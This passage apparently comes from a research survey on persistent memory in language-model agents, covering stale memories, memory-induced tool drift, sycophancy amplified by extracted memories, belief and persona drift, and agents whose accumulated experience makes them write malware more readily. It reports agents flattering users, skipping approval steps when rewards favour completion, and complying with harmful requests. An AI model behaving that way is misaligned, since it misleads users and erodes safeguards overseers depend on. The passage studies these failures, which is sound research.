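Old memories often keep their influence after the facts change, even when the agent has also stored the new information. Suppose the user who was trying to save money in March mentions a promotion and a large raise in August, then asks in September for a Lisbon hotel "at a sensible price". Similarity search may retrieve the remark about saving, because it and the request both concern money, but miss the remark about the promotion, which concerns work.

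The old remark may also have a high score from earlier successes. If it was in the context for 90 successes and 10 failures, its Memory Worth is 0.90, and it would take 80 failures in a row to lower that to 0.50. A utility like MemRL's gives recent results more weight, so with a learning rate of 0.3 it would fall from 0.90 to 0.44 after two failures. But if the user books one of the cheap hotels without complaining, the software may record another success, which would raise both scores.

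A plain store also doesn't mark the old remark as replaced, so the model has to infer that the promotion is relevant to the saving. The remark is now a stale item, one that was true when the software stored it but no longer is. Entrenchment is such an item's resistance to displacement by newer information.

A system can also make the opposite mistake and drop a valid item on weak evidence. For example, one expensive anniversary dinner doesn't mean a user who was saving money has stopped. A good updating rule has to update items when the facts change and keep those that are still valid.

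### When keeping everything is worse than keeping nothing

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm stale items can do. They ran 50 versions of a stream of 160 tasks in which an agent had to choose the right tool for each kind of input. The same choices kept working at first, but later the benchmark reversed which tools it accepted, with no visible sign of the change. A second experiment repeated this with real files and working tools.

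The table shows success rates during the reversal.

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every item available (append-only) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Clears itself after it detects failures | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA, which retires contradicted items | 95.0% | 95.0% |

TEPA files each piece of evidence under a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim. In the tool tests, the key was the kind of task and input, and the value was the tool that worked. Two items conflict if they have the same key but different values. For each active item, the software counts the observations that support it, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and computes

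$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

It retires the item if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the item's recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes. A retired item goes into an archive, as in MEMOIR, and ordinary searches no longer find it.

The second condition keeps items from becoming entrenched. An item with 20 supporting observations has a $q$ of 0.95, and it would take 49 contradictions to push $q$ below 0.3. If the recent success rate covers the last three outcomes, two contradictions are enough. Zhou and colleagues found that most changes to the thresholds made little difference, but that the agent adapted more slowly with a longer recent window.

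Without the retiring step, TEPA's success rate fell to 21.1%, about the same as with append-only memory. The step was therefore necessary, but it may not explain all of TEPA's lead. Another version cleared its memory at the exact moment the rules changed, and it scored only 81.2% even though this removes stale items sooner than TEPA can. TEPA may also have gained by keeping items that were still valid.

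Overwriting an old value with the latest successful one did no better than keeping everything. The software could write a new value only after the agent succeeded with a different tool, but the agent kept returning to the tool that had stopped working because of the old item. Du's agent had a similar problem after it wrongly recorded that a web call always fails. TEPA avoids this by treating failures as evidence against the item that led to them.

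Fixed programs made the choices in these tests, so the results describe an agent that follows its memory mechanically. Zhou and colleagues also argue more generally that keeping the stale item lowers the success rate by at least $\xi\eta$ compared with a store that holds only the current value. Here $\xi$ is the chance that the software retrieves the stale item, and $\eta$ is the chance that the agent then follows it. If the software retrieves it for 60% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the success rate falls by at least 30 percentage points.

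They conclude that memory is worse than none whenever $\xi\eta$ exceeds the benefit from items that are still current. That condition is too weak, because an agent without memory also fails some of the time. Following a stale item does harm only on tasks the agent would have got right without memory, so stale items do more harm to agents that are more capable without it.

The test of changing user preferences fits this pattern. After a full reversal, the agent succeeded 83.7% of the time without memory and only 13.8% with append-only memory. A version of TEPA that also tried out each new item on three tasks before activating it succeeded 87.2% of the time. Retiring old preferences removed the harm but produced no clear benefit, since over the whole stream this version's 91.0% success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without memory.

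In another test, the new facts arrived as plain statements and a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered the questions. Append-only memory scored 58.3%, while TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 89.0%. So overwriting is enough when someone states the new value outright and the software can tell which old value it replaces. TEPA scored 4.0% on questions that required linking several facts, and it got none right on the longest histories.

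### Changes that nobody states

TEPA can retire an item only if the new evidence has the same key. A raise and a wish to save money would probably have different keys, so the software would not detect a conflict between them.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies, without stating, that an earlier one is out of date. In some, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one thing affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The remarks appear among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation.

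Each scenario has three questions. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A misleading request assumes the old fact, such as "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" An ordinary request, such as one for this week's commute plan, mentions neither the cycling nor the injury. The table averages the results over both kinds of change.

| System | Direct question | Misleading request | Ordinary request | Overall |
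|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, history shortened to fit | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result of any model without a memory system. It usually recognised the change when asked directly, but accepted most of the misleading requests. On the direct questions, it scored 92% for changes to the same fact and 69% for knock-on effects.

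The misleading requests are a severe test. A request that says the user rides every day is itself a later statement about the user, so a model isn't simply ignoring the evidence when it believes that request. The ordinary requests are a better guide to everyday use.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, to address the problem. When a new session arrives, a model checks older items that the new information might affect, including items about other subjects. It marks each as still valid, stale, replaced or unresolved, and the agent may answer only from items that pass this check. With the same underlying model, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem still handled ordinary requests less well than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without any memory system.

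Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so the benchmark can't measure how often CUPMem would retire an item that was still valid. Some scenarios also give only weak evidence of the change. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot. The benchmark treats this as a sign that the user has moved, but the user might only be travelling.

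For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected 83,024 preference ratings from 160 people over 13 weeks and used them to set how often, and how much, life events change the preferences of invented users. A generator then wrote six months of conversation for each of 360 such users, who mention the events but never state their new preferences.

The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions. When a user's preference has changed, the old one is among the options. The best of the 25 models scored 52.8%, and all 25 chose the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers. The old statement therefore still influenced their answers, and the errors did not come only from losing track of the user.

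An even larger gap appears in a study of nine models and 27,720 test items. The figures are second-hand, from Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written commentary that gives neither the study's title nor its authors. According to Barlark, the models followed a stated change of preference almost every time. When only an event implied the change, they were right on 2.2% to 13.3% of items, compared with 93.3% for people. On the least ambiguous items, people scored 90.0% and the models 2.2%.

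Barlark reports that neither difficulty with long contexts nor a lack of reasoning time explained the failures. Some models correctly worked out in their written reasoning what the event meant for the user, but they were no more likely to act on it than models that had not.

Presenting the same items as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points. If that figure is right, much of the failure came from how the researchers posed the questions, and the lowest scores are a poor estimate of how assistants behave in normal use. But the conversational framing also made the models start overriding preferences that users had stated explicitly.

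### Updating too little and too readily

A test needs both kinds of case, real changes and false alarms, to tell good updating from a general readiness to discard. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, built such a test, called MemProbe. They adapted it from four lines of research on human memory:

- Competing associations: people learn to pair A with B and later A with C, and the experimenter sees which answer they give. In MemProbe, a conversation establishes a fact, such as the user's gym, and later adds a real update or a similar fact that shouldn't replace it.
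- Misinformation: the conflicting value comes either from a reliable source, such as a correction by the user, or from an unreliable one, such as an old tool result or a mistaken statement by the assistant.
- Strongly reinforced items: the conversation confirms some facts repeatedly and others only weakly before it challenges them.
- Reactivated items: the conversation brings up the old fact again shortly before new evidence arrives, because a recalled memory in people may be easier to change.

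There are 14 episodes of each kind, with 1,246 sessions and 224 questions in all. The questions ask what the current and previous values are, whether anything changed, who introduced a value, whether a conflicting value applied, and in what order things happened. Half of the questions come from episodes in which the fact really changed.

Each of six memory systems read the sessions one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash then answered each question from what that system retrieved. The last column covers all questions about reinforced items, whether or not the fact had changed.

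| System | Fact had changed | Fact had not changed | Reinforcement episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1% | 85.7% | 96.4% |
| Cognee | 75.0% | 88.4% | 85.7% |
| LangMem | 63.4% | 67.0% | 69.6% |
| Graphiti | 58.9% | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| MemoryOS | 54.5% | 66.1% | 57.1% |
| Mem0 | 28.6% | 54.5% | 33.9% |

Five of the six systems did worse when the fact had changed. The bias towards keeping old facts was clearest in Cognee, which was the best at leaving valid facts alone but got a quarter of the questions about real changes wrong. Gemini scored 88.8% overall when it could read each whole episode, and A-MEM came close to that.

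Ding and Wu call the first column plasticity and the second stability, but the scores also depend on other abilities. Both columns include every type of question, so a system loses points for plasticity if it accepts a new value but forgets who supplied it. Mem0's 28.6% for plasticity therefore doesn't mean it rejected 71% of valid updates. Its low scores in both columns suggest that it often lacked the information.

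Graphiti and LangMem had similar overall scores, 62.5% and 65.2%, but differed more clearly on questions about specific values. Graphiti was better at recalling previous values, with 96.4% correct compared with LangMem's 67.9%. LangMem seemed better at recalling current values, with 80.4% correct compared with 66.1%, but only the difference in previous values was significant under a strict statistical test.

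MemProbe doesn't show whether strongly reinforced items resisted valid updates, because Ding and Wu report one score for all the reinforcement episodes and don't separate valid updates to well-confirmed facts from those to weakly supported ones. A-MEM answered 54 of the 56 questions correctly, so it can't have refused many valid updates there. Mem0 scored 33.9%, but it may have resisted valid updates, accepted weak challenges or never stored the facts properly.

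The experiment also reinforced facts by repeating them in conversation, not by crediting them for successful tasks or retrieving them repeatedly, and every episode began with an empty store. It therefore can't show whether rules like those of MemoryBank or MemRL make items harder to displace. A direct test would store the same fact with high credit in one case and low credit in another, present the same valid update in both, and count how often the agent still acted on the old value.

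The analogy with human memory is also less informative than the four kinds of episode suggest. Systems that did well on one kind did well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.85 across the six systems. The scores mostly reflect general ability and don't show that reactivating an item made it easier to change.

### Failures of the store and failures of judgement

A model may give an outdated answer because it never received the new information, or because it received it and still followed the old fact. LightMem's results on STALE include both. LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases for the direct and misleading questions, so the model never had it in the rest. When the new evidence was present, the model still failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the misleading ones.

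LightMem could have resolved the conflict earlier, when the new evidence arrived. It found the old item among the three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those old items as needing an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store. For the direct questions, the search ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time and the new evidence first only 5.2%.

A model often decides what to update in the memory store, so the store can fail when the model judges poorly. CUPMem also used GPT-4o-mini, but it recognised far more changes because it asked the model about each affected item when new information arrived, instead of leaving the model to notice the conflict later.

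HorizonBench provides the clearest evidence of a failure in the answering model. Li and colleagues gave two of the newest models only the conversations relevant to each question, which ruled out missing evidence and distraction by a long history. The models did no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. The models could use the new preference, but they often failed to infer it from the event. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that models usually act on a preference once it is stated plainly.

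MemProbe found more variation in the stores. Ding and Wu inspected every wrong answer about who had introduced a value. In six to nine cases per system, the memory contained the source but the answering model missed it. The memory had lost the source in between 1 case (Cognee) and 20 cases (Mem0). That loss matters for updating because a system can't judge which value to trust without a record of whether each came from the user or from an old tool result.

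A better model helps only if the store has kept information for it to interpret. When a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, answered from the same memories, A-MEM's score fell from 88.4% to 72.8%, while Mem0's stayed at 41.5%.

Plain search had a different weakness, which showed in 12 episodes where one session mentioned the reason for a change and another gave the new value. Search over the raw sessions seldom found all of this evidence, and the model answered only 29.2% of the questions in these episodes correctly. Adding the order of the sessions to the search results raised the score only to 33.3%. When Ding and Wu supplied the relevant sessions themselves, the model could combine the evidence and answered 89.6% correctly.

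Some stored items go stale because the world changes, not the user. The guesthouse in Lisbon may have closed, for example. An agent with web access could check, but *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) found that agents often don't. In its benchmark, agents are asked for recommendations after a recent event has ruled out an obvious choice. Systems scored up to 27.5 points lower on these requests than on direct questions about the event. In more than half of the failures, the agent never searched to see whether the relevant fact had changed. These agents were tested on web search, not on a memory store, so failing to question an old assumption isn't specific to persistent memory.

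### When the evidence is unclear

An assistant can't be sure that someone has stopped saving money just because they were promoted. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore treats a preference as established, uncertain or revised. The assistant can act on the preference, ask for missing information, confirm the preference, hedge or adjust to a revision. When it is in doubt, it doesn't always have to choose between keeping the old item and replacing it.

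*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports that asking the user for consent reduced task completion by about as much as having the assistant firmly resist. It recommends asking only when the stakes are high enough, and following a permissible current instruction even if it departs from the user's earlier profile. For the September hotel search, the assistant could hedge by listing one cheap hotel and one more comfortable one. Before making a non-refundable booking, it would have a stronger reason to ask whether the user was still trying to save.

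## Do stored preferences and shared history change behaviour where they should not?

A stored preference can influence tasks it has nothing to do with. For example, an agent might remember that the user is saving money and pick the cheapest backup plan for the user's employer. The user might never notice, because agents often fill in such settings without anyone checking them. Feng and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which agents often do not act on a relevant preference, such as a pollen allergy when planning a picnic.

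An assistant that has a user's opinions stored in memory may start to agree with them, and its stated views or personality may shift over months of shared history. A long conversation can change a model's behaviour even without persistent memory, so the most useful experiments change only the memory and keep everything else the same.

### How a reading habit can change a tool setting

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of a user's private life affect how an agent uses tools on work tasks. Each of their 105 scenarios pairs a professional task with memories that reflect one of five traits: impatience, frugality, minimalism, a relaxed attitude to risk, or self-reliance. The tasks come from healthcare, finance, law, software infrastructure, education, e-commerce and marketing.

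In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The tool has a setting called "validation_mode", which controls how thoroughly it checks the data. The right choice is "comprehensive", but the agent's memory includes the fact that the user likes to skim novels quickly, and the agent chooses "quick". The user's reading habits are irrelevant to how carefully the agent should check a company's catalogue.

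To measure this effect, Dabas and colleagues ran each task in three ways: without memories of the user's habits, with five or six neutral memories, and with five or six memories that reflected the trait. The neutral memories were also about private life and matched the others in length and detail. For each condition $c$, the degradation rate is

$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|},$$

where $P^*$ is the set of settings that matter for the task and $D_c$ is the set of those that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. The measure of tool drift is the difference between the biased and neutral conditions, $\Delta = r_b - r_n$, averaged over five trials.

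Suppose the catalogue tool has four important settings. If the memories about impatience make two of them worse and the neutral memories make none worse, $\Delta$ is 0.5 for that trial. Subtracting the neutral rate removes changes that any added memory would cause, as well as ordinary variation in the settings a model chooses across identical runs.

All eight models showed the effect. Biased memories degraded 38% to 83% of the important settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The effect could be almost as large even when only a small fraction of the memories reflected the trait.

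These figures come from deliberately difficult scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each one and revised it over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Dabas and colleagues then kept the most effective version. The results therefore show that models are susceptible, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

The memories could also contain words that matched the tool's settings, such as "quick". To test the effect of this overlap, Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios that involved the same trait, so that the wording no longer matched. Drift fell from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4 but only from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so matching words explain much of GPT-5.4's drift but little of Gemini's.

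### Memory systems and real tools

In the main tests, the software put every memory directly into the context. Dabas and colleagues also had a simulated user reveal the same facts in conversation, and used three memory systems (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem) to select what to store and retrieve. The biased memories still caused much more degradation than the neutral ones. The systems often dropped the circumstances in which a preference applied, so a remark about skimming novels might become "prefers to do things quickly". Nothing in the model's context then indicated that the preference was about leisure reading.

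They next used a scanner based on a language model to look for vulnerable settings in real tools. It scanned the descriptions of 6,062 tools on 288 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and flagged 608 of them (10%). One was GitLab's tool for creating software projects. In tests of this tool, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk led the agent to make a project public instead of private, although it contained code subject to US health privacy law. These tests used copies of the tool descriptions, so the agent didn't publish anything.

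To check the scanner, Dabas and colleagues tried to cause drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 510 flagged and 330 unflagged tools would be vulnerable, so the scanner would miss roughly two in five vulnerable tools. The estimate of 330 is very uncertain because it rests on only three cases. Both tests used the procedure that searches for the most effective memories, so a vulnerable tool may show no drift with an ordinary user's memories.

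### Why models apply these preferences, and what helps

Ding and colleagues observed that a preference works as a standing instruction, which is consistent with what Dabas and colleagues found inside one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Dabas and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity when it was explicitly told to favour a trait, such as speed, and when it was told to do the opposite. The difference gave them a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the trait. Biased memories moved the activity in the same direction, although they contained no instructions. When the researchers pushed the activity in the opposite direction, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases where memory had led it to choose the wrong one.

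Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories helped only partly. When a prompt asked GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance first, its degradation rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07.

A separate relevance filter removed every biased memory from the 105 scenarios, but those scenarios keep private life and work strictly apart, which makes filtering easy. Dabas and colleagues therefore wrote 50 harder cases in which a relevant memory helps only if the model draws an inference. For example, a memory that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer matters for meal planning because it suggests the user is vegetarian. In these cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of relevant memories and let through 10.3% of irrelevant ones. Such a filter reduces tool drift but makes an agent more likely to miss a preference it should act on.

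### Does an assistant agree more with a user it remembers?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether a model becomes more sycophantic when it has information about the user. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 requests each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. In every case, Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

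Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile, which is a short description of the student that a model extracted from that history. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
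| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A fourth condition helps separate the effect of memory from that of conversation length. Jain and colleagues gave the models unrelated conversations as long as the students' histories. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, the unrelated conversations had about the same effect as the students' own.

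The memory profiles had a much larger effect on three of the models, but the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. The estimates are also less certain than the number of participants suggests. Because of how the regression is set up, the changes in the table strictly describe users who were neither men nor liberals, and only eight of the 38 students were in that group. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics, but they could easily have missed real ones with so few students in the group.

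A separate test of political explanations used only the chat histories. Overall, students did not rate the explanations as closer to their own views when the model had their history. The explanations did move closer when the model could accurately infer a student's politics.

### The correction that memory leaves out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) test more directly what memory systems add. They wrote short conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question with a known answer. The model received either the whole conversation or only what a memory system had extracted from it. They measured how often the model switched to the answer that matched the user's belief on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

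| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The conversation was the same in every row, so its length can't explain the difference. The increase also appeared in models newer than those Jain and colleagues studied. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

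Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into stored items. Mem0 mainly kept what the user had said and lost the assistant's objections. On the moral questions, its rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism, because the correction then appeared in the user's own words.

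The way the software presented the information also affected the rate. With a minimal prompt, the rate on moral questions was 12.6% when the model received the original conversation, 21.4% when that conversation was presented as if it were a set of memories, and 27.7% when the model received extracted memories instead.

This test probably exaggerates the effect in everyday use. For each moral question, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 memories, so the model received the mistaken belief with almost no other memories. In a real store, the belief would compete with many other items. In addition, a model wrote each mistaken belief to lead to a particular wrong answer.

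The same study tested three remedies with Mem0. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly reduced accuracy on LoCoMo. Including the assistant's side of the conversation lowered the rate to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted facts with a summary of both sides lowered it to 12.8%. Neither of these reduced LoCoMo accuracy.

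Both remedies have drawbacks. Bensal and colleagues got Mem0 to store the assistant's words by labelling them as the user's, so it sometimes recorded the mistake and its correction as a single contradictory opinion. The summary method had no way to reconcile new information with old, and repeated rewriting could damage the summaries, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests of consolidation.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also found that several memory systems led to more sycophancy than the full conversation did, even when they improved accuracy. On factual questions, GPT-4o mini's sycophancy rate was 37.0% with the full conversation and 47.3% with Mem0. *PersistBench* (2026) names three kinds of memory that invite sycophancy: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. Claims of expertise may be the hardest to handle, because a user's expertise is often a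 good reason to trust them.

### When an agent writes down a user's claim

An agent can also carry a mistaken claim into a later session by saving it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks, two agent systems and sixteen models. A user makes a claim in one session, and a follow-up question comes in a new one. The first session can affect the second only through a note the agent wrote.

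The follow-up answer relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% of the time when it hadn't. The 35.6% is presumably because models sometimes reach the same mistaken conclusion on their own. Newer models failed less often overall, but a saved note still more than doubled their failure rate. In 38.8% of runs, the agent also recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it. For example, "I think this supplement cures migraines" might become "This supplement cures migraines."

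The agents decided what to save, so these two groups of runs may differ in other ways. A model might be more likely to save a claim it already rates as plausible, and to repeat it later for the same reason. A better test is to change what the agent saves. When Mao and colleagues strongly instructed agents not to save such claims, the failure rate fell to the level of runs without a note. This suggests that the notes cause much of the difference.

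Correcting the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but the effect was modest. On follow-up questions in the same subject area, correcting the note lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3% for one agent system and from 37.9% to 31.6% for the other.

### Tracking a user's beliefs, and changing the model's own

Some studies of "belief drift" test whether a model keeps track of what the user believes, while others test whether the model's own stated views change.

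*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) studies the user's beliefs with a benchmark of 2,400 series of 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. After each conversation, a model estimates the user's position on several scales from −1 to 1. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with only the current conversation and with five earlier conversations retrieved from memory.

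Retrieval helped the models track changes supported by new evidence. Their average score rose by 0.09 on a measure where 1 means perfect tracking. Retrieval also helped them distinguish sessions with new evidence from sessions without it. To measure this, Myakala and colleagues took the share of sessions with new evidence in which a model's estimate moved noticeably, and subtracted the same share for sessions without new evidence. With retrieval, this difference rose for all seven models, for example from 0.51 to 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

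They report that retrieval barely changed resistance to drift, but the formula for that score doesn't measure what they intend. For sessions without new evidence, it is

$$\text{DCS} = 1 - \text{average of } \cos\big(\hat{b}_t - \hat{b}_{t-1},\; b_t - b_{t-1}\big),$$

where $b_t$ is the user's actual belief after session $t$ and $\hat{b}_t$ is the model's estimate. If the user's belief hasn't changed, $b_t - b_{t-1}$ is zero, and so is the cosine term in their version of the formula. The model then gets a perfect score of 1 however much its estimate moves. If the user's belief has changed, a model that follows the change exactly gets 0.

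The reported scores range from 0.57 to 0.81, so either some users' beliefs changed in these sessions or the scores were calculated differently. GPT-4o's low score might reflect good tracking of real changes. This weakens the paper's main conclusion that models good at following real changes are bad at resisting drift.

The users' lines were written in advance, so the tested models could not have influenced them. Yet Myakala and colleagues also interpret a low score as a sign that the model is pushing the user towards a new opinion.

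In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured changes in models' stated beliefs by asking each model a question, giving it a task that filled its context, then asking again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. When the other model used persuasion techniques, such as presenting information, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7% of its answers.

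The effect was smaller when nobody was trying to persuade the model. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models chose their own sources for a research task, the changes ranged from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tools whose use implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. The models' choices with these tools changed too, but not always by the same amount as their stated beliefs. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its stated answers and 25.6% of its choices. During persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

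These tests show that text in the context can change a model's answers, but none of them used persistent memory. An agent that stored the same arguments and retrieved them later might carry the change into new sessions, depending on what the memory system kept and the wording it used.

### Keeping a companion in character

AI companions depend on a stable persona, meaning the character traits and manner of speaking that the model is supposed to maintain. Models can lose their persona even without persistent memory. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

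Memory can sometimes help a model stay in character. *AI YOU Town* (2026) compared a persona description that the software regularly refreshed from memory against a fixed description followed by the full conversation. Seven agents with different personalities played 100 turns of Werewolf, a game of accusation and deception. Refreshing the description reduced personality drift in three of four models, most clearly in GPT-4o-mini, where the drift score fell from 0.036 to 0.008. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, drift rose slightly, from 0.013 to 0.015. Both versions had access to earlier events, so the test does not show what would happen without memory.

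Users may find it hard to notice when a companion's memory fails. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), people spent a month with a Japanese-language companion. A defect prevented its memory from accumulating, and the companion gave no sign of this. The researchers could not link what users perceived to the logs. They warn that a commercial companion could keep chatting fluently after its memory stops working.

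Users do not always want an agent to remember more. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one participant liked it when a companion asked whether a batch of jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried, because the question continued a shared activity. But participants objected when a companion returned to experiences they considered settled or brought personal information into an unrelated task. This resembles tool drift, except that it occurs in conversation, where the user can see it happen.

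### Memory or just a long conversation?

The studies differ in how well they can separate these explanations.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What the comparison can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Dabas and colleagues | The same request with biased and neutral memories | The effect of what the memories contain, without a long conversation |
| Bensal and colleagues | The same conversation in full and as extracted memories | The effect of extracting and presenting memories |
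| Jain and colleagues | No context, unrelated chats, the user's chats and a memory profile | The effect of length, and partly that of the profile |
| Mao and colleagues | New sessions with and without a saved claim | An effect that crosses sessions, although agents usually chose what to save |
| Myakala and colleagues | Estimates with and without retrieved sessions | The effect of retrieval on tracking the user's beliefs |
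| Geng and colleagues | Answers before and after a task that fills the context | The effect of the task and its text, not of persistent memory |

The evidence that memory itself causes unwanted changes is strongest for tool settings and sycophancy. It is much weaker for a model's own beliefs and persona, where most of the evidence comes from single conversations.

Researchers could test companions in the same way as tools, by starting new sessions with the same persona and giving the model no memories, memories of its own user, or equally long memories of a stranger. If a stranger's memories caused as much drift as the user's own, the extra text would be the likely cause. If only the user's own memories caused drift, the cause would be something in the shared history. Repeating the test with the original conversations in place of the memories would show whether the memory system had made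 the problem worse.

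## Can accumulated experience make an agent less safe?

Most experiments so far have found that accumulated experience can make an agent less safe, even when every stored item comes from harmless work. Attackers can also plant harmful items in a memory store.

### Why a store may hold few refusals

Suppose a user asks an agent to charge a hotel to a company card that the user isn't allowed to use. The agent should refuse, but if the software counts a task as successful only when it ends in a booking, it will record the refusal as a failure. Under a rule like MemRL's, the refusal would lose utility and a completed booking would gain it, so the software would favour the booking for similar requests later. A shortcut, such as skipping an approval step, can gain utility in the same way. This credit is misdirected because the reward measures whether the agent completed the task, not whether it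 should have.

A store can also lack refusals even when no scoring rule excludes them. An agent that has done 500 ordinary tasks has 500 stored examples of doing what the user asked. When a harmful request arrives, the search returns the ordinary tasks that most resemble it, and agents tend to copy retrieved examples.

### A coding agent that refused less often

Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) with SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes strategies based on its past attempts. They ran SE-Agent with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds, then gave the same model 160 requests to write malicious software, with and without the accumulated memory in its context.

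The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the memory and 54.4% with it, a drop of 45.0 percentage points. Unsafe completions rose from one request (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). The remaining 40 responses with the memory were neither refusals nor successful malware, so they were presumably irrelevant or incomplete code.

A second test used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, with the memory mechanism of another system, AgentNet. Experience from programming exercises lowered the model's refusal rate from 46.3% to 11.9% and raised unsafe completions from 53.1% to 75.0%. The refusal rate fell by 34 percentage points, but by 74% in relative terms.

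The SE-Agent test changed more than the memory. The original prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. The new one added an instruction to learn from earlier successful tasks, along with strategies that would total thousands of characters if they were of ordinary length. Shao and colleagues did not test a control prompt with the same instruction and harmless filler in place of the strategies, so the result can't separate the effects of the stored content, the instruction and the longer context.

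The length of the added strategies is an assumption, but the extra instruction appears in the published prompt, and wording of this kind affects how often a model refuses. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of the requests in one agent design and 36.3% in another before either agent had learned anything.

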